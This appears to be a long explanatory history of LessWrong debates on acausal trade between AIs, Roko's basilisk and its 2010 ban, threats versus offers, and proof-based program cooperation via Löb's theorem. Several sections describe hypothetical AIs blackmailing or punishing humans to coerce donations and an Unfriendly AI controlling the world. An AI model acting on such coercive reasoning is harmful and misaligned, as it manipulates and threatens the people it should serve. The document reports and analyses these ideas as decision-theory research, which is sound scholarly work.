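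"Yes, I forgot about that," Nesov replied, although the paperclip maximizer that restores humanity had been his own example a year earlier. He was still unsure how well the argument worked, because he had no formal model of it. He then restated it in terms of the problem he had posed in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with Friendly AIs that people could have built, but did not, in the role of Omega.

| Counterfactual mugging | Trade between the two AIs |
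|---|---|
| A coin lands tails when it could have landed heads | History leads to an Unfriendly AI when it could have led to a Friendly one |
| The agent hands over $100 | The Unfriendly AI uses a small part of its world for human values |
| After heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 | The Friendly AI would have used part of its world for the Unfriendly AI's goals |
| Omega predicts whether the agent pays | The Friendly AI works out whether the Unfriendly AI would pay |

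People do not take part in this exchange. Nesov stressed that the game "is not with you personally", because one person controls too little to influence an AI that runs the world.

The comparison leaves out an important difference. Omega doesn't need the $100 and pays according to a rule stipulated in the problem, whereas a Friendly AI gives up part of its world only because it expects something in return. The Friendly AI therefore faces a counterfactual mugging of its own, with the Unfriendly AI as its Omega. Each AI has to predict an agent that is also predicting it, while Nesov's original problem needs only one predictor.

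### The trade in numbers

Nobody in the thread calculated what such a deal would be worth, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose an Unfriendly AI arises with probability 0.9 and a Friendly AI with probability 0.1, and whichever arises controls one whole world. For each AI, the value of a world is the square root of the share that serves its goals, so a quarter of a world is worth half as much as all of it.

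Without trade, the Unfriendly AI expects 0.9 × √1 = 0.9, judged before anyone knows which AI will exist, and the Friendly AI expects 0.1. Now let the Unfriendly AI give up 1% of its world and the Friendly AI 50% of its own. The expected values become

Unfriendly AI: 0.9 × √0.99 + 0.1 × √0.5 ≈ 0.966

Friendly AI: 0.1 × √0.5 + 0.9 × √0.01 ≈ 0.161.

| | Value if the Unfriendly AI arises | Value if the Friendly AI arises | Expected value |
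|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfriendly AI's goals, no trade** | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |
| **Unfriendly AI's goals, with trade** | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.966 |
| **Friendly AI's goals, no trade** | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| **Friendly AI's goals, with trade** | 0.100 | 0.707 | 0.161 |

Both gain because the first small share of a world is worth much more than the last. Human values gain 0.1 from 1 percent of the Unfriendly AI's world, while the Unfriendly AI loses only 0.005 by giving it up. Once the Unfriendly AI exists, that loss corresponds to the $100 the mugged agent pays. The Unfriendly AI will never receive the half of a world that the Friendly AI would have given it, just as the mugged agent never receives the $10,000.

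The trade also depends on how well the two AIs predict each other. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the other AI gives up part of its world if you would do the same, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so if you would not. Before it is settled which AI will exist, the Unfriendly AI stands to lose about 0.0045 by promising and could gain 0.0707, so it should agree if *q*₁ exceeds *q*₀ by more than about 0.06. The Friendly AI stands to lose 0.029 and could gain 0.09, so it needs a margin of about 0.33. On these terms, the Friendly AI, which was less likely to exist, needs much better evidence about its partner. It could accept weaker evidence if it offered less than half its world.

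A paperclip maximizer that values every paperclip equally has no diminishing returns. If the Friendly AI's values follow the square root but the paperclip maximizer's do not, the paperclip maximizer expects 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941 with the deal. That is still more than the 0.9 it expects without one, so the deal still works.

The trade fails if both sides value resources linearly. Suppose each AI is equally likely to arise and gives up the same share, *x*. Each then expects 0.5(1 − *x*) + 0.5*x* = 0.5, the same as without trade. Changing the odds or the shares does not help, because one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

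Two linear agents can still profit if each is better placed to produce what the other wants, as in Nesov's fork from 2009. His remark about producing value where it takes the fewest resources relies on the same gain. The argument that a ruined humanity would get a share of the future therefore works only if at least one side has diminishing returns or the two worlds differ in what they are better placed to produce.

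### Better than a dead planet

Nesov concluded from this that a Friendly AI is the best outcome, but that an Unfriendly AI is still much better than a disaster that ends civilisation and leaves no AI behind. An Unfriendly AI would use a little of its world for human values in exchange for what a Friendly AI would have done for it, whereas such a disaster would leave nothing to trade. In his follow-up comment he wrote that, given the choice, you should accept an Unfriendly AI in place of such a disaster, as long as this reduces the chance of a Friendly one only negligibly.

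In the illustrative figures, with the terms of the deal held fixed, human values get 0.707 in the Friendly AI's world, 0.1 in the Unfriendly AI's and nothing on a dead planet. Moving one percentage point of probability from the dead planet to the Unfriendly AI adds 0.001 to the expected value. Moving a point from the Friendly AI to the Unfriendly one subtracts 0.006. Nesov said it is never good to shift probability from a Friendly AI to an Unfriendly one. If nobody could have built a Friendly AI, an Unfriendly one would also have no reason to give human values a share.

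He had two other reasons to think the future was worth something even if an Unfriendly AI was certain. First, an AI with remotely human-like preferences might care about ours out of sympathy and give them a fair portion of its world without any trade. Second, a Friendly AI could have existed, and he counted the worlds where it does exist at full value. He told Shulman that "whether something is real or counterfactual is morally irrelevant".

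The ranking depends on this, but readers who had refused to pay Omega because the heads branch was not real would not accept it. The Unfriendly AI must also reason similarly. Like the agent built after the coin toss in the 2009 discussion, it comes into existence after the outcome is settled. If its builders gave it goals only about the actual world, it will keep everything, and humanity will get nothing from the trade.

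PhilGoetz, another commenter, disputed the assumption that the future must belong either to one all-controlling agent or to nobody. He compared it to someone in the eighteenth century assuming that the only stable arrangement was for one agent to be king. He also said that nobody had yet investigated how a world of many independent AIs would turn out.

Another reader replied to the follow-up comment that an Unfriendly AI would spread and might reach aliens who would otherwise have built a partly friendly AI of their own. The reader thought this effect was mostly negligible, because if the aliens could have built such an AI, it too could trade with the Unfriendly one.

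Shulman was more interested in the shape of human preferences, meaning whether going from nothing to a small share is a larger or smaller improvement than going from a small share to a large one. If getting from a small share to a large one matters much more, nearly everything depends on the worlds where a Friendly AI wins. If getting a small share matters more, small concessions from Unfriendly AIs can supply much of the value. Nesov asked what anyone should do differently in the two cases, since the ranking is the same in both. Shulman suggested worrying less about individual or national shares and cooperating more with other people.

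A reader later asked Nesov whether he still believed the ranking. He said it was still his best guess, but he was significantly less certain because other analogies gave different answers and his argument was not much more rigorous than those. He also did not see how anyone could use these considerations. The reader proposed working out in advance how to build a probably unfriendly AI and launching it only if some other catastrophe was about to kill everyone, but admitted that this could easily go wrong.

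### Finding a partner among countless candidates

The examples so far involve two AIs with a shared history, each of which could plausibly work out what the other wants. Dai was thinking about trade across all possible worlds, and the number of possible partners worried him. "How do they manage to 'find' each other?" he asked, calling the problem a combinatorial explosion. If possible AIs differed in just 100 independent yes-or-no features, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of them, more than 10³⁰. An AI would have to pick a partner from among them that had also picked it.

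Nesov replied that ordinary decisions face the same explosion of possibilities. There are far too many futures to single one out and steer towards it, but you can still choose actions whose consequences are good "in bulk". He expected trade between possible worlds to work similarly, since it uses the same decision-making algorithm. You usually wouldn't know exactly who you were trading with, but you could estimate that your actions were, on balance, in the right direction.

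JoshuaZ, another commenter, asked whether the set of high-measure future worlds, those that carry most of the probability, wasn't a lot smaller. All the futures you need to consider develop from the same present under the same physical laws, so most of the probability falls on outcomes that are alike in the ways that matter. A farmer can expect a harvest without knowing where each grain will land. Possible trading partners have no such common starting point, and they may want entirely different things.

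An AI that sets aside resources for possible partners in general also differs from a farmer because its return depends on prediction. Those partners must include it in their own calculations and know what to do for it.

Each partner also gets less when an AI divides what it offers among many. Suppose the Unfriendly AI in the example above divides its 1% equally among 100 possible partners with unrelated goals. Human values then get 0.01% of its world, which is worth √0.0001 = 0.01 to the Friendly AI, or 0.009 in expectation. The Friendly AI would lose 0.029 by giving up half its world, so it should refuse those terms and offer at most about 17%. With enough partners, the Friendly AI would get too little in return to justify offering much.

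Nesov had been more cautious in 2009, when he expected an AI to trade only with partners it could understand clearly. That limit protects humanity's share because it excludes most candidates. Trading in bulk would bring many of them back, and each would have a claim on the same resources.

He eventually gave up the later position. In his reply to JoshuaZ in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3*, he agreed that the comparison with future worlds was "a bad analogy". He wrote that he no longer endorsed the view that "global acausal trade is probably feasible", although it still seemed to him "a stable conclusion" that such trade was theoretically possible. It is unclear when he wrote this. The words "no longer" imply a gap after the original exchange, but it could have been months or years.

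He withdrew the claim that trade on a global scale would probably work in practice. Two AIs that share most of their history and understand each other's goals do not have to search through every possible mind, so Dai's worry applies much less to the paperclip maximizer and the Friendly AI that people nearly built. They still have to think of each other and settle on the same deal. An undated comment in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes acausal trade as a way of expanding coordination. According to the comment, choosing a policy without updating helps agents use coordination that already exists, but does not establish it between agents who had never thought about each other.

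## July 2010: threats, a deleted post and restricted discussion

An agent that can predict how you would respond to an offer can also predict how you would respond to a threat. Carrying out a threat after it has failed leaves the threatener worse off. But a policy of carrying out threats may still benefit the threatener if the other side foresees it and gives in, just as a policy of giving could benefit the giver in the trade that Shulman and Nesov discussed in June 2010.

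### The baron and the countess

In a March 2010 post, Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the forum, described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a decision theory workshop. RationalWiki, a wiki critical of Less Wrong, traces the idea of acausal blackmail to this post in its article *Roko's basilisk*. In the model, a baron and a countess have had an affair, and each loses 100 units of value if it becomes public. The countess can pay the baron 10 units. The baron has four possible tactics, and the countess works out which one he has chosen and chooses her best response.

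| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reveal the affair | Refuse to pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal it | Refuse to pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Refuse to pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she refuses | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last tactic, blackmail, is the baron's best. Since the countess pays, he never has to reveal the affair, so it doesn't matter how much revealing it would hurt him. Armstrong noted that the baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace.

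This result depends on who adapts to whom. The baron compares his tactics while the countess treats his choice as fixed, which gives him what Yudkowsky called a "superior epistemic vantage" that they cannot both hold. If the countess refuses whatever he does, the baron does best by keeping quiet. A reply in the comments stressed that the model only shows that someone can blackmail a countess designed in this particular way.

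In an undated comment, one reader explained that he stayed out of the argument because he was confused about "acausal/timeless/counterfactual trade/blackmail". He called the workshop recent. If the comment dates from that spring, he was already grouping trade with blackmail before Shulman used "acausal trade" in June.

### Roko's argument

On 23 July 2010, according to RationalWiki, a prolific contributor called Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was then an intern at the Singularity Institute. The post is no longer on the forum, but LessWrong's reference article *Roko's basilisk* quotes its central passage.

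Roko's argument was about a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had proposed giving such an AI the goal of carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko reasoned that this AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because it could prevent so much harm. It might therefore have a policy of punishing people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give more. Roko called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He thought the AI would especially target people who had considered this argument, since they were better able to predict the punishment.

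Roko's argument depends on the same link between decisions as acausal trade. The AI cannot change what donors did before it existed, and it gains nothing by punishing them afterwards. Its policy can influence donors only if they predict it accurately enough for their decisions to depend on what the AI would actually do. The argument reverses the roles in Nelson's 2007 deterrence plan, in which people threatened a future AI.

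The post also suggested a way out, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation, some version of the buyer wins, and Roko thought this would fulfil the buyer's side of the bargain. According to RationalWiki, the scheme also involved acausal trade with Unfriendly AIs in other branches.

Roko used the argument as an objection to Yudkowsky's plan, though many later accounts present it as a reason to donate. He concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI. In the comments, he proposed replacing its goal with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", the people who work or donate to prevent extinction.

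### Yudkowsky deletes the post

Yudkowsky replied on 24 July, according to the references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article on the episode. He was answering Roko's remark that the idea had given someone at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capitals, not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail him in enough detail to give them a motive to follow through. As LessWrong quotes him, he saw an obvious equilibrium in which you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", but he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally. If any acausal trade was worth doing, he thought people should leave it to a Friendly AI.

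According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the comments within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false. He asked people to stop discussing "the banned topic" and said he would ban any comments about it. Roko deleted his other posts and comments and left the site. He returned briefly a few months later and said he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

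Yudkowsky's reply led many outsiders to assume that he believed Roko's argument. But in a comment later in 2010, he wrote that the post "was, in fact, wrong" and that correctly programmed Friendly AIs should not be a threat. Some years later he explained himself more fully on Reddit, in a comment that LessWrong also quotes. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko and had never thought that the AI in the post would torture anyone. He had deleted the post because he feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and because he thought spreading it could not benefit anybody. His July 2010 reply is consistent with this, since in it he warned about distant superintelligences in general. But he did not say there that Roko was wrong about Friendly AI, an omission he later called an error. In 2014 he added that an AI would prefer you to believe its threat without having to use resources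 to carry it out, and that nobody on Earth knew enough about such an AI to rule out a bluff.

The LessWrong wiki says commenters broadly rejected the argument, while RationalWiki says some complained that merely reading it had put them at greater risk. Both may be right, because RationalWiki also says the deleted comments included extensive refutations. RationalWiki also reports a 2016 survey of current and former forum members, in which 9% of 1,606 respondents said the idea had made them anxious. Another 12% said it had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent readers in general.

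### Telling a threat from an offer

To follow Yudkowsky's rule, you have to be able to tell trades from blackmail. Suppose another agent wants something from you that would leave you 10 units worse off. It might offer you a benefit of 30 units in return, or threaten to do you 100 units of harm if you refuse. The table compares your results with a baseline of zero, your result if the other agent had never considered you.

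| | You go along | You refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | +20 | 0 |
| **Threat** | −10 | −100 |

In both rows, going along is better than refusing, so an agent that compares only these two options will accept the offer and give in to the threat. The offer lets you do better than zero, which is your payoff if the other agent had never thought of you, while the threat leaves you below zero whatever you do. One commenter pointed out in December 2010 that you would want a trader to choose you but a threatener to choose somebody else.

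That comment appears under Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), which asks why the baseline should matter. People usually take "do nothing" as the baseline and count anything worse as harm. But once someone has blackmailed you, that baseline is no longer possible. If you ignore it and look only at the remaining payoffs, you cannot tell blackmail from trade, and somebody who refrains from hurting you seems to be doing you a favour, as in Nesov's example, "A charitable gift of not blowing up your car". He suspected that "blackmail" might just be how it feels when your mind has already concluded that you should not cooperate. If so, the advice not to respond to blackmail leaves the difficult part, working out when not to cooperate, to intuition.

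One commenter suggested that a message from another agent is a threat if your situation looks worse after you hear it than it did before, and an offer if it looks better. This test would work for many ordinary demands, but it doesn't apply to agents who only predict each other, because they never send a message.

Another proposed test was to ask what the other agent would have done if it thought you could not respond to incentives. Suppose a child is drowning and a passer-by wants $1,000 from you to save him. If the passer-by would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, this is blackmail. A paperclip maximizer would have let the child drown, so the same demand from it is an offer. The commenter who proposed this test acknowledged the problem that agents would have a reason to make themselves cruel so that their threats would count as offers. Nesov asked which of your choices counts as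 not responding, since you might be someone who gives away $1,000 by default.

Sometimes the two sides start from different defaults. Another reader pointed out that when firefighters go on strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. An AI that shared its wealth only with those who had helped to build it would raise the same difficulty. It is offering its helpers a reward if the default is a world without the AI, but threatening to leave people out if the default is a world in which the AI shares with everyone.

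### A policy of refusing

If you can recognise a threat, there is a simple argument for ignoring it. Suppose the threatener gains *g* if you give in and pays a cost *c* to carry out the threat if you do not. Let *r*₁ be the chance that you hand over what it wants if its policy is to threaten you, and *r*₀ the chance that you do so if it makes no threat. Threatening you is worth *r*₁*g* − (1 − *r*₁)*c*, and leaving you alone is worth *r*₀*g*, so the threat pays only if

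(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*g* > (1 − *r*₁)*c*.

If you ignore threats, *r*₁ equals *r*₀ and the left side is zero. The threatener then has nothing to gain and may lose something by carrying out the threat.

You may not have to refuse every time. In Armstrong's example, *g* is 10 and *c* is 100, and the countess pays nothing unless the baron threatens her. His threat is worth making only if she gives in more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. If carrying out the threat harmed him less, she would have to refuse more often to deter him.

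A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit, discusses people who ignore threats. In a world where everyone can see everyone else's dispositions, Parfit favoured ignoring threats and keeping promises. An updateless agent can reach the same conclusion by comparing policies. Once the threat has arrived, giving in means losing 10 and refusing means losing 100, but a policy of refusing may prevent the threat.

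The policy works less well against someone who would carry out a threat whether or not it could succeed. Suppose someone would certainly threaten you if you were known to give in, and you would lose 10 by giving in. If you refuse, you lose 100, but only when you meet someone who threatens people regardless of their policy. So refusing is better as long as the chance of meeting such a person is below 10%.

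One commenter suggested that a blackmailer might deliberately commit to threatening even people who never give in, hoping that everyone else will adapt. Another replied that this commitment does not get the blackmailer what they want. That is true if the targets really never give in, but the commitment would work if it made them change their policy. The question is again whether the baron adapts to the countess or she adapts to him. According to LessWrong, nobody has yet formally solved the problem of defining a blackmail-free equilibrium.

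Yudkowsky later described a less absolute policy, also quoted by LessWrong. You and another person have $10 to divide, and you think $5 each is fair. The other person demands $6 and threatens to leave you both with nothing. You agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns them slightly less on average than the $5 they would have got by asking for the fair share. You need a view of what is fair, which is another kind of baseline, but you don't have to decide whether the demand is blackmail.

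Yudkowsky's advice not to think about blackmailers in detail is a separate defence. Without communication, a threat can influence you only if you work out for yourself that someone would make it. A forum member compared this to a spy whose enemy could threaten the spy's family. The threat is useless if no message about the family can reach the spy and the enemy knows this. But the same ignorance would prevent you from trading with the blackmailer, because a trade also requires you to predict what it would do.

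The ban provoked a threat. RationalWiki reports that one user promised to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post, hoping to bring about harmful regulation and so make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Members took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

### Public discussion after the ban

Yudkowsky had banned discussion of Roko's argument, but the deletion of Roko's post also removed comments on related questions. Nesov wrote in December 2010 that he had already raised the problem of defining blackmail in a comment thread under the post, and that his discussion was deleted too, although it was "not exactly on that topic". He returned to the question in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, where he asked readers not to mention powerful AIs or Friendly AI. A long public discussion followed, so people could still debate threats in the abstract.

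Some members censored themselves. One mentioned an idea from the deleted comments, that a future AI might simulate history without the suffering, but withheld the context because he respected Yudkowsky's "dictatorial right to stop that discussion". Another answered questions about the ban by private message.

The ban also limited what outsiders could learn, because members could not explain Roko's argument or say publicly what they thought of it. According to LessWrong, RationalWiki remained the main source on the incident for several years. Late in 2010, a researcher who had been Roko's roommate in Oxford estimated that the deletion had led more people to read and think about the idea than would have if the post had stayed up. LessWrong also says the ban attracted attention to the subject. According to RationalWiki, moderators lifted the ban in October 2015.

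It is much harder to tell whether the ban reduced public discussion of acausal trade itself. Nobody seems to have compared the number of posts before and after July 2010, and a count would miss whatever people decided not to write. Some of the work was already private. Roko's former roommate said the post was based on garbled versions of research he had done at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and discussed with Roko. The reader who was confused by Armstrong's post had heard of rough notes on related ideas at that institute and the Singularity Institute, but had not been able to get them. The forum's wiki published its definition of acausal trade in March 2012, while the ban was still in force.

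## 2010 and 2011: programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other

Dai's updateless agent relies on a subroutine called a "mathematical intuition" to estimate what would follow from each of its possible outputs, but *Towards a New Decision Theory* does not explain how the subroutine works. In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on the forum as Cousin_it, replaced the subroutine with a search for formal proofs. He also showed how two programs with different code could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. Each program needs access to the other's source code, so his result does not settle the argument between Dai and Yudkowsky about AIs that cannot check each other's programs.

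### Deciding by proof

In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the agent and its world are both ordinary computer programs. The world program calls the agent program and returns a number, the utility. Nothing is random, and the agent has the source code of both programs. For Newcomb's problem, let output 1 mean taking only the opaque box and output 2 mean taking both. The world program is then roughly this:

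```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The line that sets "opaque" contains Omega's prediction, and the next line contains the actual choice. Both call the same program.

The agent checks every proof up to some maximum length, looking for theorems of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then picks the theorem with the highest U and returns its A. Here it easily proves that returning 1 gives $1,000,000 and returning 2 gives $1,000, so it returns 1.

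One of these theorems has a false premise, because the agent does not return 2. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns a billion" is true. An agent that proved it would take both boxes. Slepnev explained that the agent cannot prove it if the axioms of arithmetic are sound. The agent would act on the proof by returning 2, and world() would then return 1,000, so the theorem would be false. Under the same assumption, the theorem with the highest utility is always correct, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it.

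The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot rule out finding a proof of some higher utility later in the search. Slepnev wanted to explain how a deterministic program with complete knowledge of its own code can still consider what it "could" do.

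He acknowledged in the comments that the method works only if the world depends on nothing about the agent except its output. A world program that read the agent's code could penalise this algorithm, and no algorithm does well in every world of that kind. He also called the search "completely impractical".

### Controlling a number that is already fixed

One reader asked why the agent needed proofs when it could replace each call to agent() with 1, run the world program, do the same with 2, and choose the number that gave the better result.

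An agent can work out what each action would earn by substituting that action for the calls to agent() in the world program, but only if every call is visible. In the version of Newcomb's problem in Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Omega makes its prediction with a different program, agent2(), which always returns the same output as agent() but may look nothing like it. Replacing only the visible call leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes always seems to earn $1,000 more. An agent that searches for proofs can avoid this mistake by proving that the two programs return the same output.

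The world program takes no input, so its code alone determines its result, just as the definition of pi determines each of its digits. Nesov explained how an agent can still control that result. The agent usually can't calculate the result before deciding, but it can make statements about its own output true, and whatever follows from those statements also depends on its decision. He called this "ambient control" because the agent may affect the result through any part of the world that depends on its decision.

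Dai had already allowed for programs that produce the same output as the agent using different code. Nesov added that the problem's description should not specify what depends on the agent's output. The agent should work this out from the code, since a list of the obvious connections may leave out the important ones. A trader with a distant partner is in this situation. The partner's program contains no call to the trader's, so the partner's choice can depend on the trader's only through facts about how the two programs work.

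Nesov also concluded that a problem's description doesn't need to list counterfactual worlds and give each its own utility. The agent can care about the actual world alone, and the alternatives then appear as the "if" clauses in its proofs. This fits what he had told readers of *Counterfactual Mugging*, that the heads branch exists only in an imperfect model of the world.

### How Löb's theorem produces cooperation

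When two copies of Slepnev's agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the world program calls the same agent twice, so the two moves must match. The agent can prove that cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1, so it cooperates.

Programs with different code need another way to cooperate. If two programs simulate each other, A simulates B simulating A, and neither finishes. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself avoids this loop, but it defects against a program that differs by a single character.

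In Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), programs A and B each have the source code of both. A checks all proofs up to an enormous length, cooperates if it finds a proof that A and B return the same output, and otherwise defects. B does the same, possibly with a different proof system and length limit. Slepnev was formalizing Yudkowsky's suggestion to cooperate exactly when you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do.

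Both searches succeed, even though each program's output depends on what the other finds. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself.

Let P be the statement that A and B return the same output. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for both programs to find.
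2. A finds the proof and cooperates, and so does B.
3. Their outputs are therefore the same, so P is true.
4. This reasoning uses only the source code of A and B, so the formal system can carry it out. The system therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Neither program runs the other, and both searches end because each checks only finitely many proofs. P would also be true if both programs defected, but they defect only if they fail to find a proof, and Löb's theorem ensures that they find one.

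Against a program that always defects, A also defects. A cooperates only if it finds a proof that the two programs' outputs are the same. If it found one here, it would cooperate while the other program defected, making the proof's conclusion false. A can't use this argument to stop early because it can't prove that its own proof system is reliable, so it has to finish the search.

Slepnev had been studying the subject for four days and warned that his proof might be wrong, so other members checked it. Each program has to prove a great deal about the other, but it does not have to prove that the other's proof system is correct. If B uses shortcuts to search faster, A only has to prove that B will either cooperate or go on to the full search.

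Finding the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. Slepnev guessed that it might be about 10,000 bits long, which means trying up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Another member estimated that a home computer could search for proofs of about 50 bits, and a computer the size of the universe about 500. Slepnev doubted that the result would ever have a practical use. One reader suggested that the programs give each other their proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But both programs would then have to define a valid proof in exactly the same way, so this approach has the same weakness as comparing code.

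### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed Slepnev's idea into a general theory. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Take two versions of FairBot. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates, *B* the statement that the second does, and □*P* the statement that *P* has a proof. From the definition of FairBot,

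□*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.

A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each, so

□(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*),

and by Löb's theorem both cooperate. As long as arithmetic is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The two versions may be in different programming languages. They may even use proof systems that contradict each other, provided that the systems share a sufficiently strong common part.

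FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot adds an axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without the axiom, it could not cooperate with itself. The table compares both programs with one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

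| Opponent | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Same program written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues could not show that PrudentBot is the best program of its kind. They found obstacles to several natural definitions of "best".

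People who write such programs for real competitions use much cruder methods. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, described a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated only if the opponent's text, taken by itself, meant that it would cooperate. Two programs with this rule would presumably defect against each other, since neither cooperates unconditionally. Filan thought the rule did not quite make sense, but said such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code.

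### True theorems that lead to bad choices

A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* saw a danger in the theorems with false premises. Suppose output 1 earns 1,000 and output 2 earns 5, but the agent's mathematical intuition makes it almost certain that output 1 would earn only 1. The agent then returns 2, so "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1" is true because its premise is false. A mathematical intuition could therefore give high probability only to true statements and still make the agent choose badly.

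*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) uses a choice between 5 and 10 to explain how proof-based agents can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent could prove that it takes the 5. It could then prove that it does not take the 10, and therefore that if it takes the 10, it earns 0, since any "if" statement with a false premise is true. If it finds this theorem before the correct one and stops searching, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. The system can therefore prove that if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, which also lets two programs cooperate, the agent makes the worse choice and takes the 5.

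The argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it searches. Slepnev's original agent avoids the problem if its length limit is high enough, because it also finds the correct theorem for the 10. If it proved two different results for that action, it could prove that it never takes the action, and then that the action would earn any amount. It would then take the 10 after proving that it doesn't, which is impossible if its proof system is sound.

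Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that accepts proofs from a separate search program. The agent takes a payoff of 5, although 10 is available, after receiving a valid proof that no action gives more. Slepnev, who credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, warned that a designer could create such a searcher by accident. If working out the payoff of 10 requires a long computation, the correct proof becomes longer while the misleading one stays about the same length. A searcher that tries the actions with the shortest proofs first may then find the misleading proof.

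Nesov proposed a fix called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing utilities, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. If the proof system is sound, no such proof can exist, so the agent cannot use one to derive a false value for the action. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, only this kind of strategy guarantees the best choice. But he found it unsatisfying that an agent should sabotage its self-knowledge, and he was unsure whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

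### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Dai had pointed out in 2009 that extra computing power can make an updateless agent worse off in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Drescher recast this as a version of Newcomb's problem in April 2010, and Slepnev published it on the forum in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it knows what is in the opaque box. It sees no way for its choice to change the contents, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

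Slepnev formalized the problem with two proof searches. The agent checks proofs up to length *M* and the predictor only up to a much smaller length *N*, but the predictor has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can deduce that the agent will prove that the opaque box holds some amount *X*, and therefore that taking one box gives *X* and taking both gives *X* + 1,000. To take one box, the agent would need another proof that one box gives more than *X* + 1,000. It would then have proved two different results for the action it takes, which would make its proof system inconsistent. The predictor therefore concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

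One reader thought the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage, because the two proof systems can't both assume each other's consistency without becoming inconsistent. A later post, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, describes one case in which a proof-based updateless agent takes one box and another in which it takes both. A commenter there wrote that taking both boxes may be right for an agent that doesn't know whether the predictor's proof system is consistent.

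### Which deal do the programs look for?

Slepnev and Barasz showed that cooperation without communication is logically consistent, even between selfish programs written by people who never met, if each program can read the other's code. But an AI that wants to trade with a distant civilisation, or with an AI that nobody built, would first have to work out its partner's code from general knowledge. The proofs do not cover how to do this, or what to do when the AI knows its partner's code only roughly.

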